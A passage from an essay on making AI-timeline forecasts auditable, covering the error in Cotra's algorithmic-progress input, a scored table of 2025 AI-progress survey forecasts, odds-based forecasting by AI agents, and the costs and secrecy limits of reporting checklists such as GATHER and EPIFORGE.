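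She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow test but not on an AI that didn't exist yet. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

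Her notes let us divide the error between her source and her adjustment. The source's halving time of 16 months implies that algorithms become 1.68 times as efficient each year. Her adjustment cut this to about 1.3, and the later figure was 3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that multiply, the adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap and the choice of source for 70%.

An error in this input has a large effect on the date. If available computation grows at a constant rate, then

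wait = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth)

In Epoch AI's data, the computation used for training grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.3 for better algorithms gives total growth of about 4.7-fold a year, while multiplying by 3 gives about 10.8-fold. The higher rate shortens the wait for human-level AI by 35%, however much more computation is needed. If it needed a trillion times as much as today's AI, the wait would fall from 18 years to 12. This simple calculation shows that one underestimated input could move the date by many years, though it isn't a rerun of Cotra's model.

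If Cotra had published only "2053", critics in 2026 could have said little more than that the date looked late. They might have blamed her whole approach of forecasting from computation, even though her projections of spending and prices had held up well. Because she listed the inputs separately, anyone who accepts her framework can replace the bad input and keep the rest.

The diagnosis is still incomplete. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the 2053 median yet, and the retrospective evaluates it against newer forecasts that could also be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological comparisons fit how far AI seems to have come, but this impression can't replace a test of the requirement.

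The report card also shows why a shared record of assumptions would be useful. Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI on its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but it too assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year. A public table listing each model's value for such common quantities, with its source and date, would have shown readers that the same mistake could affect both forecasts. Modellers could also use the table to see which forecasts to update when a better estimate appears.

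### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters can get feedback much sooner on questions that resolve within a year. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project. The table shows the main numerical questions. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

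| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
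| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

EPIFORGE asks forecasters to compare their results with a simple alternative, and the simplest is to predict no change. The median forecast was more accurate than a no-change forecast on every question in the table except the last. The difference was small on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7 points and the no-change forecast by 9.

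The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old baseline explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, partly because many participants who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- or threefold.

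The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question.

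The outcomes used to score the forecasts also had problems. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error in the median forecast, so scorers need dated versions of their results too. The RE-Bench result came from five of the seven tasks and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

Scoring well on one-year forecasts doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for real research.

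Writing down each step might also improve the forecast. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents calculate a starting probability, then record each further piece of evidence as a number that multiplies the odds. For example, if one piece of evidence doubles the odds and the next multiplies them by 1.5, a starting probability of 20% rises to 43%.

They tested this on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average Brier score on questions from the prediction market Polymarket was 0.123, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent and 0.149 for the market's own prices. The method also changed how the agents searched and calculated, so record-keeping may not explain all of the improvement. Many of the questions were about share prices or sport, where past data give a natural starting probability, which forecasts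 of when AI will take over AI research lack.

### Costs

Full documentation takes time. Cokljat and colleagues expect GATHER to add to authors' work, and Grimm and colleagues say that an ODD description is usually 5 to 10 pages long, or more than 30 for a complex model. Few people will read that much. A forecaster in a hurry could publish a one-page form with the forecast and add the full description later under a new version number. The form should come first because it contains the assumptions and scoring rule, which lose much of their value if the forecaster writes them after seeing new results.

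A completed form can also make a weak forecast look respectable. Stevens and colleagues warn that compliance with GATHER "is not an indicator of a study's quality". Yet *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease risk, turned EPIFORGE into a score out of 18 and rated papers from "low" to "very high". The ratings cover only reporting, but a reader could easily take "very high" as praise for the maps. A forecaster could fill in every row for the 2,000-hour calculation and still be wrong because the doubling time changed the next month. It is safer to publish the form without a total score.

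Secrecy is harder to deal with, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence and have commercial and security reasons to protect it. The health checklists allow for some secrecy. EPIFORGE lets authors withhold code over concerns about intellectual property or misuse, but asks them to state those concerns. GATHER asks authors who can't share data to name whoever holds the rights to it.

A forecaster can publish a model even if one of its inputs is secret. For example, a forecaster who relies on METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic can publish the code with AI's share of the acceleration as an adjustable parameter, and list the dates the model gives for shares of 40%, 60% and 80%. Outsiders still can't check the 80% figure, but they can check everything else and see how much the date depends on it. Companies could also deposit dated forecasts with an outside body and release them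 once the information is no longer sensitive. Others could then score the forecasts, but too late to help anyone who had to act on them.
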